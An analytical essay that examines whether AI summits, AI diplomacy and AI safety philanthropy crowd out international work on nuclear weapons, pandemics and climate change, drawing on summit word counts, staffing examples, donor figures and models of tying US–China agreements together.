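The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts the words and promises that leaders devote to each subject. Scott (2026), in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, found that the share of words on digital technology, including AI, rose from 13% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too high, because the 2,157 words Scott counted are 35% of the 6,140 that Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, gives for the whole summit. Over the same period, climate change fell from 35% of the words to 14%, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 performance on climate change* (2026).

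Word counts give a different picture from these percentages, which on their own seem to show AI replacing climate change. In the table, the total for Hiroshima is calculated from Scott's count and percentage, and the climate figures for 2023–2025 are each summit's total multiplied by the published share. The Evian figures are based only on the titles of the nine documents.

| G7 summit | All words | Digital technology, including AI | Climate change |
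|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | About 30,000 | 3,927 | About 10,500 |
| Apulia, 2024 | 19,795 | — | About 2,600 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 6,140 | 2,157 | About 900 |
| Evian, 2026 | 9,161 | 1,011 | 0 |

G7 leaders wrote less about digital technology in 2025 than in 2023, but its share of their text rose because they cut nearly everything else by more. They wrote roughly 9,600 fewer words on climate change in 2025 than in 2023, and none of that space went to AI.

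Most of the climate text had already gone by 2024, when Joe Biden was still US president. Development rose that year from 21% of the words to 42%, while the number of promises leaders made on technology fell slightly, from 37 to 33. Italy, the host, wanted to concentrate on Africa and migration, so its priorities explain the change better than AI does.

The 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis offers the strongest evidence that AI displaces other risks. Leaders made 150 promises there, of which 70 were on digital technology, and about two-thirds of those 70 were on AI. None of the seven documents they issued before the chair's summary mentioned climate change by name, and leaders took no action on health, according to the G7 Research Group (2025). The documents were short, and technology took up over a third of their words, which left little room for other subjects.

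But Canada's government, which chaired the summit, had chosen subjects that Trump would accept. It got some climate work done by promising action on wildfires. E3G's *Why the G7 summit still matters for climate* (2026) reports that France followed Canada's example the next year and avoided naming climate change so as not to clash with Washington. AI may have benefited from climate's absence without causing it. A host who needs an agreement will look for subjects that nobody objects to, and in 2025 AI was one of them. Choosing AI for this reason could still do some harm, since leaders who have a respectable AI statement are under less pressure to agree on something harder.

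If AI had been keeping climate change out of summit communiqués, climate should have returned at the 2026 Evian summit, where AI took up less space. Kirton found few promises on AI itself at Evian, and the only digital statement concerned children's safety online. Yet there were no promises on climate change, so something other than AI was keeping it out.

Health did better, taking up 17% of the Evian text with statements on Ebola and cancer. Ebola wasn't on the agenda until May, when the WHO declared an outbreak in central Africa an international emergency. A month later, the leaders issued a separate 824-word statement on it, with 11 promises. The G7 Research Group's *G7 performance on health* (2026) found that health's average share rose from 13% between 1996 and 2015 to 18% in the following decade. So health and digital technology both gained space during the years when AI reached the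 agenda.

Nuclear weapons are harder to track in these texts because they usually appear under particular countries. At Evian, a 725-word statement covered Iran and North Korea along with Ukraine, Lebanon, Gaza and the South China Sea. Even if the whole statement had been about nuclear risk, it would have made up only 8% of the total.

These counts have other weaknesses. A sentence on AI and electricity might count under both technology and climate. The G7 also leaves out China and Russia, and the length of a passage doesn't show how long leaders discussed the subject. At Evian, AI got very little of the leaders' text, but they met the heads of AI companies in the final session. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that this was only the second time in 52 years that the leaders had held a formal session with business representatives during a summit.

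### The G20 and the UN General Assembly

AI takes up even less space in the G20, which includes China, Russia and the largest developing countries. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, leaders made five promises on AI out of 195, or less than 3%, the G7 Research Group found. The total has changed by far more than five for other reasons, falling from 242 in 2023 to 174 in 2024 (Kirton and Warren, 2024, *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*).

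World leaders also speak each September in the UN General Assembly's General Debate. In 2023, the first debate after ChatGPT's release, 39 speakers mentioned AI, about a fifth of the total. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) calls this a sharp rise but finds that all digital subjects made up only 2.51% of the words. Speeches in the General Debate averaged 123 sentences between 1970 and 2014, according to *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), so that share equals about three sentences in a typical speech. The most common concerns in 2023 were still climate, development and peace, according to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023).

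A comparable count for 2026 might look different, since AI has become much more prominent. But a speech can cover more than one risk. In September 2025, the Vatican's foreign minister spoke at length about both AI and nuclear weapons. The text is in Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025), which sorts such passages by country, so readers could count how many governments raised one subject, both or neither.

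The meetings held alongside the speeches compete more directly because they take place within a few days. On 24 September 2025, nearly 100 countries presented climate plans at a special summit, according to IISD (2025), and the Security Council began a debate on AI. On the 25th, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opened the meeting that launched the Global Dialogue (Baerbock, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). On the 26th, the Council resumed its AI debate for 50 minutes (UN, *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales*, 2025), and the Assembly held its annual meeting on eliminating nuclear weapons.

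Guterres spoke at both the Council's AI debate and the launch of the dialogue, but his chief of staff delivered his statement at the nuclear meeting. This may have been a small case of displacement, but Guterres also held 148 bilateral meetings and gave 20 speeches during the session, according to Global Issues' *'Hot debates about hot topics', a strength not a weakness* (2025), so there is no particular reason to think the two AI events kept him away. Tuvalu, Samoa, Vanuatu, the Maldives and San Marino, all small countries, spoke at the nuclear meeting despite the crowded week, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2025 International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

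### Who does the work?

Most AI summit organisers came from outside nuclear, health and climate diplomacy. France chose Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, to prepare the Paris summit, and India's technology ministry organised the one in New Delhi. Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run the CERN laboratory, for the next summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Lower-ranking officials have similar backgrounds. The EU's governments sent the draft New Delhi declaration to their working party on telecommunications, as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows.

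Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit came closer to taking someone from another field. The prime minister appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, who had been Britain's chief negotiator for the G7 and G20. Someone who can get 20 governments to agree on a text about AI could probably also get them to agree on one about pandemics. But Black was on a fellowship at Oxford at the time, so Britain didn't have to take him off another negotiation.

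Foreign ministries have also been creating permanent technology posts since before the AI summits. Denmark appointed its first "tech ambassador" in 2017. The UN secretary-general appointed an envoy on technology in 2022, and the envoy's office became a permanent part of the UN secretariat in 2025. Ministries rarely say whether they hired new staff for these posts or moved people from other teams, or whether those people's previous work stopped, so the posts show very little about whether AI takes diplomats away from other risks.

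Ministers are more likely to cover both AI and an older risk. Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at the Global Dialogue, and Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) describes him as Switzerland's environment minister. His department covers the environment, transport, energy and communications, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). A single speech in Geneva can't have taken much of his attention from climate policy, but the 2027 summit could take some.

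For years, small delegations have complained about parallel sessions at climate and health negotiations, because one delegate can't attend two sessions at once. Until recently, AI added little to this problem, since most small countries weren't involved. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries had joined none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The Global Dialogue is open to all countries, which is fairer, but it also adds to the workload of those with the fewest diplomats. To have a say in the rules, they have to take time from other work.

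Some small countries have taken on a good deal of the work. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue, according to the UN (2026), and both run missions that follow the whole UN agenda. Countries like theirs face a harder test in 2027, when they can expect the second Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit, the annual World Health Assembly and the mid-year climate talks within about two months. The Biological Weapons Convention also has a review conference that year. If AI is crowding out other work, small missions should be missing some of these meetings, and attendance lists would help show this.

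### An illustration: ten negotiators

Suppose a foreign ministry has ten negotiators: four on nuclear weapons, three on pandemics and three on climate. It decides it needs two people on AI. It can move two of the ten, hire two more, or move one and hire one. The AI staff might work only on AI, or spend half their time on subjects that overlap with other risks, such as biosecurity or AI in nuclear command.

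| Ministry's choice | Full-time equivalents on other risks if AI staff work only on AI | If they spend half their time on biosecurity or NC3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Move two | 8 | 9 |
| Move one and hire one | 9 | 10 |
| Hire two | 10 | 11 |

With *m* people moved, *h* hired and a share *s* of the AI team's time going to other risks:

*Effort on other risks = 10 − m + s(m + h)*

If the ministry moves *m* people from other risks to its AI team and hires *h* more, the team has to spend a share *s* = *m*/(*m* + *h*) of its time on other risks to keep the ministry's total time on them unchanged. If the ministry moves one person and hires one, that share is half. If it moves two and hires nobody, the team would have to spend all its time on other risks, leaving none for AI.

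The total can hide large losses for a single risk. Suppose the ministry moves two of its three climate negotiators to AI, and one of them splits the week evenly between NC3 and biosecurity. The total is 9, but nuclear weapons and pandemics each gain half a person while climate loses two-thirds of its team. The table also overstates the value of overlap when the subjects don't match. Someone who tests AI models for biological dangers counts as half a person on pandemics, but may be no help in negotiating who gets vaccines.

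Hiring new diplomats for AI can also take staff away from other risks. If the finance ministry would otherwise have funded two pandemic negotiators, creating two AI posts leaves pandemic diplomacy with two fewer people than it would have had, even though no one was reassigned.

The timing of AI summit work can matter more than the total time it takes each year. A negotiator who spends three weeks on an AI summit gives up about 7% of a 45-week working year. But if those are three of the last four weeks before a treaty deadline, the negotiator will miss most of the important bargaining.

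The US–China AI dialogue is close to the table's middle column, because the economic officials who lead it don't work on nuclear weapons or disease. The US State Department is closer to the right-hand column, because it has put AI in a new bureau for emerging threats, under the senior official who is also responsible for nuclear and biological arms control. Staff there could use what they learn about AI in nuclear talks, but no such talks are under way.

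### War, budget cuts and changes of government

The largest recent losses of diplomatic capacity have had little to do with AI. In July 2025, the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 US-based staff, including the last members of the office that had represented the country in climate negotiations. It also merged its bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. Trump had ordered the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement six months earlier, and his government wanted a smaller department in any case. Although the reorganisation also added an AI-related bureau, the dismissed climate negotiators did not move to AI negotiations.

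The UN has cut more than 2,000 posts because member states, above all the United States, haven't paid what they owe. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, down from $3.7 billion. With fewer staff, the UN can't easily take on a new subject, so the Global Dialogue may take more away from other UN work now than it would have five years ago. Still, cancelling a two-day dialogue would do very little to reduce the budget shortfall.

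War has taken attention from both climate and AI. According to the G7 Research Group's review of climate change, the fighting involving Iran, Israel and the United States was diverting leaders from climate before the Evian summit. Goheen (2026), in *G7 France*, expected the resulting oil crisis to overshadow the summit's plans for AI too. Kirton thinks the war also reduced what the leaders achieved on economic imbalances, one of France's first priorities. When a crisis takes attention from AI and climate at the same time, we can't infer from a fall in climate cooperation whether AI caused it.

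The change of government in the United States can explain several changes that look like AI displacing other risks. The Ebola statement at Evian promised support for UN humanitarian work but didn't mention the WHO, which the United States had left. Wilkens (2025), a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, warned that even a minimal reference to climate might not survive the American G20 presidency of 2026. Washington planned only four working groups for that year, on themes including deregulation, energy supply chains and new technology, according to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*. Other members had also wanted fewer groups, but the United States decided which subjects to keep. Even if it dropped technology, it would be very unlikely to replace it with climate.

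## Does AI take money away from work on other risks?

Donations for AI safety have grown very fast since 2024, and little of the new money seems to have been diverted from nuclear, pandemic or climate work. Nuclear work lost its largest donor, but that donor announced its departure in 2021, before most of the growth in AI funding. AI is a better explanation for why other large donors haven't replaced the lost funding.

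### Which AI money could compete?

Companies and investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into chips, data centres and AI models. They expect a profit and would not otherwise give the money to arms control or vaccines. Foundations and governments spend far less on AI safety, meaning research, testing and policy work to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of them also fund nuclear or pandemic work, so their spending on AI safety could take money away from that work.

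AI diplomacy costs even less, since the money goes mostly to salaries, travel and interpreters. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, calls itself one of the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy on catastrophic risks. Its whole programme on those risks received $10.8 million in 2025, and the dialogues it supports cover nuclear stability as well as newer threats. So donors probably spend at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year on unofficial AI talks.

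Commercial investment in AI could even help other causes by enriching people and institutions that then donate to them. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to donate $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of donors.

### How much do donors give to each risk?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its AI funding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

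The table compares this growth with funding for the other risks. The AI figures add up giving by the donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of these amounts are estimates, and the total counts some money twice because donors also give through one another. The biosecurity figures are Coefficient's own. The nuclear average comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022). The nuclear figure for 2021 comes from a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, which cites a grants database. The climate figures come from *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026).

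| Work funded | Annual amount | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, main donors | About $550 million in 2025 | About $1.8 billion expected in 2026 |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient only | $65 million in 2025 | Over $150 million by about September 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons, all private donors | About $47 million a year in 2014–2020 | $27 million in 2021 |
| Cutting emissions, foundations only | $6 billion in 2024 | Up 30% on 2023 |

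Climate work still receives far more money than AI safety, and early signs suggest that climate funding held steady or rose in 2025. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that climate work received between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, including money from individual donors. Most of this pays for things like clean electricity and better farming, and very little pays for diplomacy.

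Nuclear work is at the other extreme. In 2026, Coefficient approved $160 million for one new AI research organisation, Resolution, which is more than three times what all private donors together used to give to nuclear work in a year.

Nuclear donors could have paid for only a small part of the AI boom. Coefficient's annual AI funding will have grown by more than $830 million between 2024 and 2026. If every nuclear donor had switched to AI, their $47 million would account for less than 6% of that increase. Moving money from AI to nuclear work could have a much larger effect, because a tiny share of the AI money would greatly expand the nuclear field.

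### Why nuclear funding fell

The MacArthur Foundation, an American funder of nuclear work since the 1980s, gave about $15 million of the $47 million a year. In February 2021, it announced that it would leave the field. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who all worked on the programme, explain in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to its ambitious goals in the time available, and they don't mention AI.

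Their explanation may be incomplete. When Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote about MacArthur's exit in *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, one reader replied that the foundation's review had covered only its work on uranium and plutonium, and that internal politics and shifting priorities had driven the wider exit. MacArthur was also leaving other fields. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* describes four such exits within a few years, and reports that nuclear groups had the most acute problems because their field had so few other donors.

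None of these accounts involves AI, and ChatGPT was still almost two years from release. The decline had also begun before MacArthur's announcement. Nuclear funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, according to the figures in the forecasting question. Annual totals can be misleading because a foundation may record a multi-year grant in a single year, but bookkeeping alone is unlikely to explain a 60% fall.

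AI had more to do with the shortfall in nuclear funding that followed. Todd says the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work, but FTX collapsed in November 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had already hired two specialists to run a nuclear programme, and they were left with about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Open Philanthropy had enough money to step in, but it raised its standard for grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity.

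Without AI, Open Philanthropy might have replaced MacArthur as a funder of nuclear work. But it might instead have spent more on biosecurity or malaria and still given nothing to nuclear work. Todd wanted someone to fill the gap, but he didn't think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake.

Some money has since returned. In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens started a consortium with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give a year.

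The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. It awarded $5.4 million, though it considered more than $68 million in proposals promising, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Longview is trying to raise money, so it has a reason to count more proposals as promising. By contrast, Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work on AI and biosecurity. Funding the rest of the promising nuclear proposals would have cost about 6% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

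### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for spending so much more on AI. Its staff think AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, so a grant made now would do more good than one made later. They also expect many new donors and want to build organisations that could use the money well.

Coefficient Giving's spending on other causes has grown too. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. If the total rose from about $670 million to $1 billion and AI's share rose from a quarter to a third, spending on everything else still grew from about $500 million to $650 million. Nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. Early that year, Coefficient announced its largest grant up to then, $276 million for malaria nets,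 made jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

But a cause can grow and still get less money than it would have without AI. Coefficient tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds. When its staff decide that AI grants have become more valuable, they should move money to AI until the next grant there is no better than the next grant elsewhere. Other causes lose exactly what AI gains if the total is fixed, but if it is growing, they may just gain less than they would have. Berger acknowledges that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds.

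Coefficient Giving has no dedicated fund for nuclear work. The most natural place for it would be the fund for catastrophic risks that fall outside Coefficient's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. That fund has given over $400 million, but *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which describes it, names AI and bioengineering as its two main concerns and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Much of the money supports research fellowships, careers advice and networks of people interested in catastrophic risk. A nuclear specialist might benefit from some of that, but none of it is a budget for nuclear work.

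### The argument among people who work on these risks

Many of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members have traditionally compared causes as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that a "tidal wave" of members now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety, and that prominent organisations act as if nothing else matters.

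Some of them defend the shift by arguing that AI will make other work pointless. If advanced AI goes well, it could solve many other problems, and if it goes badly, progress on those problems won't have mattered. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck suggests a more moderate version, in which AI might, for example, halve the expected value of other projects. A nuclear project that looked three times as good as the best AI project would then still be one and a half times as good. AI could also make some other work more valuable by worsening an existing danger, and nuclear risk is a plausible example.

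Clatterbuck also points out that the way donors budget can create competition between causes. If a donor puts AI in the same category as other existential risks and keeps that category's budget fixed, every dollar for AI has to come from nuclear or pandemic work. The donor's malaria budget would not shrink, even if an extra dollar for malaria did less good than one for arms control. The causes most like AI would therefore lose the most, even though they are also the ones AI diplomacy might be expected to help.

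There is less evidence about people than about money. Toma predicted in 2022 that MacArthur's exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" from nuclear work, and Todd later wrote that people with decades of experience would no longer be able to find jobs. Neither claim shows where those people went. AI companies pay far more than arms control groups, which gives technically trained specialists a reason to move to AI. But some people have moved the other way, including Matthew Gentzel, who helps manage Longview's nuclear fund and previously worked at OpenAI and on a US government commission on AI.

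Longview Philanthropy has decided to close a public fund that supported work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, but apparently not to shift its focus to AI. It explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running such a fund took too much attention and that it was better at advising major donors. The fund had granted only about $3.5 million in four years. Longview went into 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, a much more even split than the split in funding.

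### Do new appeals raise total giving?

Economists have studied a similar question about ordinary donors. When a charity launches a big appeal, people may give more in total ("lift") or give less to other charities ("shift"). *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) followed 107,559 British donors who held bank accounts for charitable giving. The accounts recorded 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. During that time, Britain's main aid charities launched six joint appeals for disasters abroad, including the Haiti earthquake and the war in Syria.

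The three economists compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, allowing for seasonal patterns and public holidays. Donations to the charities running the appeals were 381% higher in the first five weeks and about 70% higher over the 20 weeks. Donations to all other charities rose by 10% at first, fell below normal for several weeks and then recovered, so their 20-week total was almost unchanged. If all the extra money had come from other charities, their donations would have fallen by about 4.5%, which the data rule out. Total giving rose by almost 7%.

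Total giving to other causes was unchanged, but one group, health charities, received about 5% less over the 20 weeks. Funding for AI could likewise take money from work on one catastrophic risk even if total funding for the other risks stayed the same.

American data show a similar pattern. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2020), Deryugina and Marx used tax records to study 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. For each death, people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2 million more to charity. Charities in those areas did not lose donations. In many laboratory experiments, however, people who give to one cause give less to others. Gee and Meer reviewed the research in *The Altruism Budget* (2019) and called the evidence "decidedly mixed".

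These studies apply only loosely to AI. A household can give £50 to an earthquake appeal by spending less on restaurants. A foundation has no personal spending to cut, so any extra money for AI must come from its other grants, from new donors or from money it would have given away in later years. It also makes a few large decisions, which may be very different from the average of 100,000 small ones. And a disaster appeal fades within weeks, whereas donors have been increasing their AI budgets for years.

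Coefficient seems to be using at least two of those sources. In 2025 it raised over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, more than double the year before. Berger also writes that Good Ventures is eager to give its money away faster. Other causes lose least when the money comes from new donors, provided those donors would not have supported those causes anyway. Faster giving is riskier for other causes, because money that Good Ventures spends on AI in 2026 will not be available for a pandemic in 2036, and comparing this year's budgets would not show that loss.

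### AI money for biosecurity and nuclear work

Alarm about AI also brings in money for work on other risks, and biosecurity has gained the most. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding has grown at least fivefold since 2024. When it asked for new biosecurity proposals in 2026, it warned that AI could make it easier to develop a novel biological weapon. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from AI, has also made biosecurity a priority.

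Much of this money should be useful even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen. Coefficient's plan for preventing a biological catastrophe has four parts: better protective equipment, such as reusable respirators; buildings that limit the spread of disease; systems that detect unknown pathogens; and faster development of medicines and vaccines. All four would also help in a natural pandemic. But they are mostly technical projects, so they won't help settle the dispute over sharing vaccines.

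The money also changes which dangers experts study. Coefficient's 2026 call was for work on engineered threats. A biologist who spends the year testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice can't spend it tracking bird flu on farms, though there may have been no funding for the farm work anyway.

The AI connection seems to have brought only modest sums to nuclear work. Longview Philanthropy says its nuclear fund has a "particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection", including how new technologies affect command and control. The fund also pays for research on limiting arsenals and for Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. At the consortium's launch, an official at the Carnegie Corporation of New York told Axios that emerging technologies were complicating nuclear threats. This suggests that interest in AI may have helped the founders make their case, though they were also responding to MacArthur's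 exit.

The consortium's first grants show little sign that AI is taking over nuclear philanthropy. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 awards, none with AI in its title. The closest to AI is a $385,000 grant, about 7% of the money, to Perry World House for work on confidence-building measures, US–China competition and emerging technologies. Three projects on nuclear weapons and conflict in space received about 25%. Most of the others deal with long-standing subjects, such as managing a crisis, estimating the size of China's nuclear programme and modelling the effects of a nuclear war. Some of these researchers may well look at AI, but the donors have not made it a condition of funding.

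AI has therefore added to the biosecurity budget and pushed it towards engineered threats, but it has mostly not changed nuclear donors' priorities. Nuclear specialists might reasonably prefer a larger budget, even if it favoured work on AI. If Coefficient offered $20 million a year for work on AI in nuclear command, it would roughly make up for the fall in funding that Todd describes, from $50 million to $30 million. Some experts would have to change subject to get the money, but those who had already lost their jobs would be better off, and people who understand how a nuclear launch order works would be useful in any future arms talks.

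### Have governments moved money to AI?

Governments have made much larger cuts than any foundation, but they have mostly given reasons other than AI. In February 2025, Britain announced that it would reduce foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, a cut of roughly £6 billion a year. Aid pays for much of the country's work on global health and climate abroad. The government said the money would go to defence. Britain's AI Safety Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, less than 2% of one year's cut in aid, and that money came through the ministry for science and technology, not the aid budget.

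The gap is even wider in the United States. In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved. The year before, it had allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, so closing the institute would have offset about a thousandth of the cut.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons offers a broader explanation, unrelated to AI. In Sharing4Good's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*, it argues that the countries cutting money for the UN, humanitarian work and development are the ones rearming. The campaign exists to oppose nuclear weapons, so it has an interest in making this comparison, but the British case supports its argument.

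Climate finance is too large for AI safety funding to affect it much. Rich countries provided over $100 billion in public climate finance for developing countries in both 2023 and 2024, according to NRDC's *Where Do We Stand on International Public Climate Finance?* (2026). Together, the main AI safety donors expect to give the field less than 2% of that in 2026. In June 2026, the World Bank dropped its target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with a climate benefit under pressure from the Trump administration, which objects to climate spending itself.

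A budget would show a transfer if the government cut a particular health, climate or arms control programme and spent the savings on AI safety or AI diplomacy. Neither Britain nor the United States presented its aid cuts that way. Smaller transfers could still happen inside a ministry, where one budget line may pay for both arms control and emerging technology. If officials moved $500,000 from arms control to emerging technology, the published total wouldn't change, but a small arms control office could lose two or three staff.

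## Should AI talks be tied to talks on other risks or kept separate?

Governments can make an AI agreement depend on one about nuclear weapons, disease or the climate, or they can negotiate each subject separately. Tying subjects together lets negotiators trade concessions, but a quarrel over one subject can then stop work on all of them. Most detailed proposals for the US–China talks favour a narrow AI dialogue that the two governments could widen later. This approach is probably right for formal agreements, but separation protects talks less than it seems to, because the worst US–China quarrels tend to disrupt several subjects at once.

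### How many agreements survive a crisis?

Suppose two governments have one agreement on AI and one on nuclear weapons, and each has a 0.8 chance of surviving the next crisis, independently of the other. If the agreements are separate, the average number still in force afterwards is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If they are tied so that the failure of one ends the other, the chance that both survive is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and otherwise neither does, so the average is 2 × 0.64 = 1.28.

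Tying the agreements together therefore has to get at least 25% more of them signed to make up for the extra failures. Suppose that in separate talks the AI agreement would certainly be signed, and the nuclear one would be signed with probability *q*. Separate talks would then leave 0.8(1 + *q*) agreements in force on average. A package that both sides were certain to sign would do better only if *q* were below 0.6. Even if the nuclear agreement had no chance of being signed alone, the package would need a more than 62.5% chance of being signed to do better than the AI agreement alone.

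Large packages do especially badly. If agreements on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate were separate, an average of 3.2 of the four would stay in force. If the failure of any one ended the other three, the average would be about 1.6.

These figures assume that a crisis over one subject makes trouble over another no more likely. In August 2022, however, a single visit to Taiwan led China to halt cooperation on several subjects at once, though no package tied them together. If *ρ* is the correlation between the survival of the two agreements, then:

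*Average in force if tied = 1.28 + 0.32ρ*

| Correlation | Separate agreements in force | Tied agreements in force |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

If every crisis ends both agreements or neither (a correlation of 1), tying them together has no downside. The correlation looked high in 2022 but lower in 2024, when China accepted the human-control statement four months after suspending nuclear talks.

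Tying agreements together might also make each one more likely to last, because a government that broke one would lose both. Poast found something similar in alliances with trade provisions. In the example, a package would do as well as separate agreements if it raised each one's chance of survival from 0.8 to about 0.89. That seems possible if both governments value both agreements, but not if one government accepted one of them reluctantly.

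### Four ways to organise the talks

| Design | What a dispute over one subject stops | How AI talks could help with other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Formal package | Every agreement in the package | Governments trade concessions |
| One risk dialogue with working groups | One group, or the whole dialogue | Groups pass on problems that they can't solve alone |
| Separate talks with shared staff or lines | Usually one set of talks | The same officials carry contacts and methods across |
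| Fully separate technical talks | Usually one set of talks | Experts publish or pass on what they learn |

The package deals under discussion in Washington mostly concern technology, not other catastrophic risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject a deal in which the United States would sell China better chips in return for limits on China's open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also think McGuire asks too much by wanting AI safety agreements that would constrain both countries. Adding missile notifications to such a deal would bring in defence ministries that have no part in the current talks. Kissinger's attempts to link issues aren't encouraging either, since his clearest success may have been a concession Moscow was already offering.

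*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, September 2026), contains the most developed plan for a standing dialogue. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and military sides. They would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set rules for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. The model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled a meeting under that agreement in August 2022, so a narrow scope isn't enough to keep meetings going.

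Their plan covers only AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would go further, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter. He wants to bring other nuclear powers into the human-control statement and work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. He also wants the two countries to cooperate on using AI for climate and public health. An umbrella dialogue could do all this, but an angry government could then suspend all of it at once. Letting each working group continue unless a government suspended it by name would help a little.

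Sharing staff looks more promising. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest that the US State Department could lead on the AI incident channel. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Russia. A diplomat directs that centre, with a military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government.

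Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, is also its coordinator for AI affairs and has co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Including him in the talks with the United States, which He Lifeng's trade team leads, would take almost no effort. But Sun also rejected the American proposal for strategic stability talks at the NPT conference. His presence could help ideas pass between AI and arms control, but it wouldn't make his government want to adopt them.

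MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the AI talks fully separate. They want specialists to meet regularly and compare methods for testing models and limiting misuse, without either side making concessions in return for the other's cooperation. Export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Each government would then act on what it had learnt without waiting for the other. They see the human-control statement as an example, because each country had its own reasons for the policy and the presidents negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. But Sullivan describes the negotiation as long and difficult, which suggests that agreement was harder to reach than they imply.

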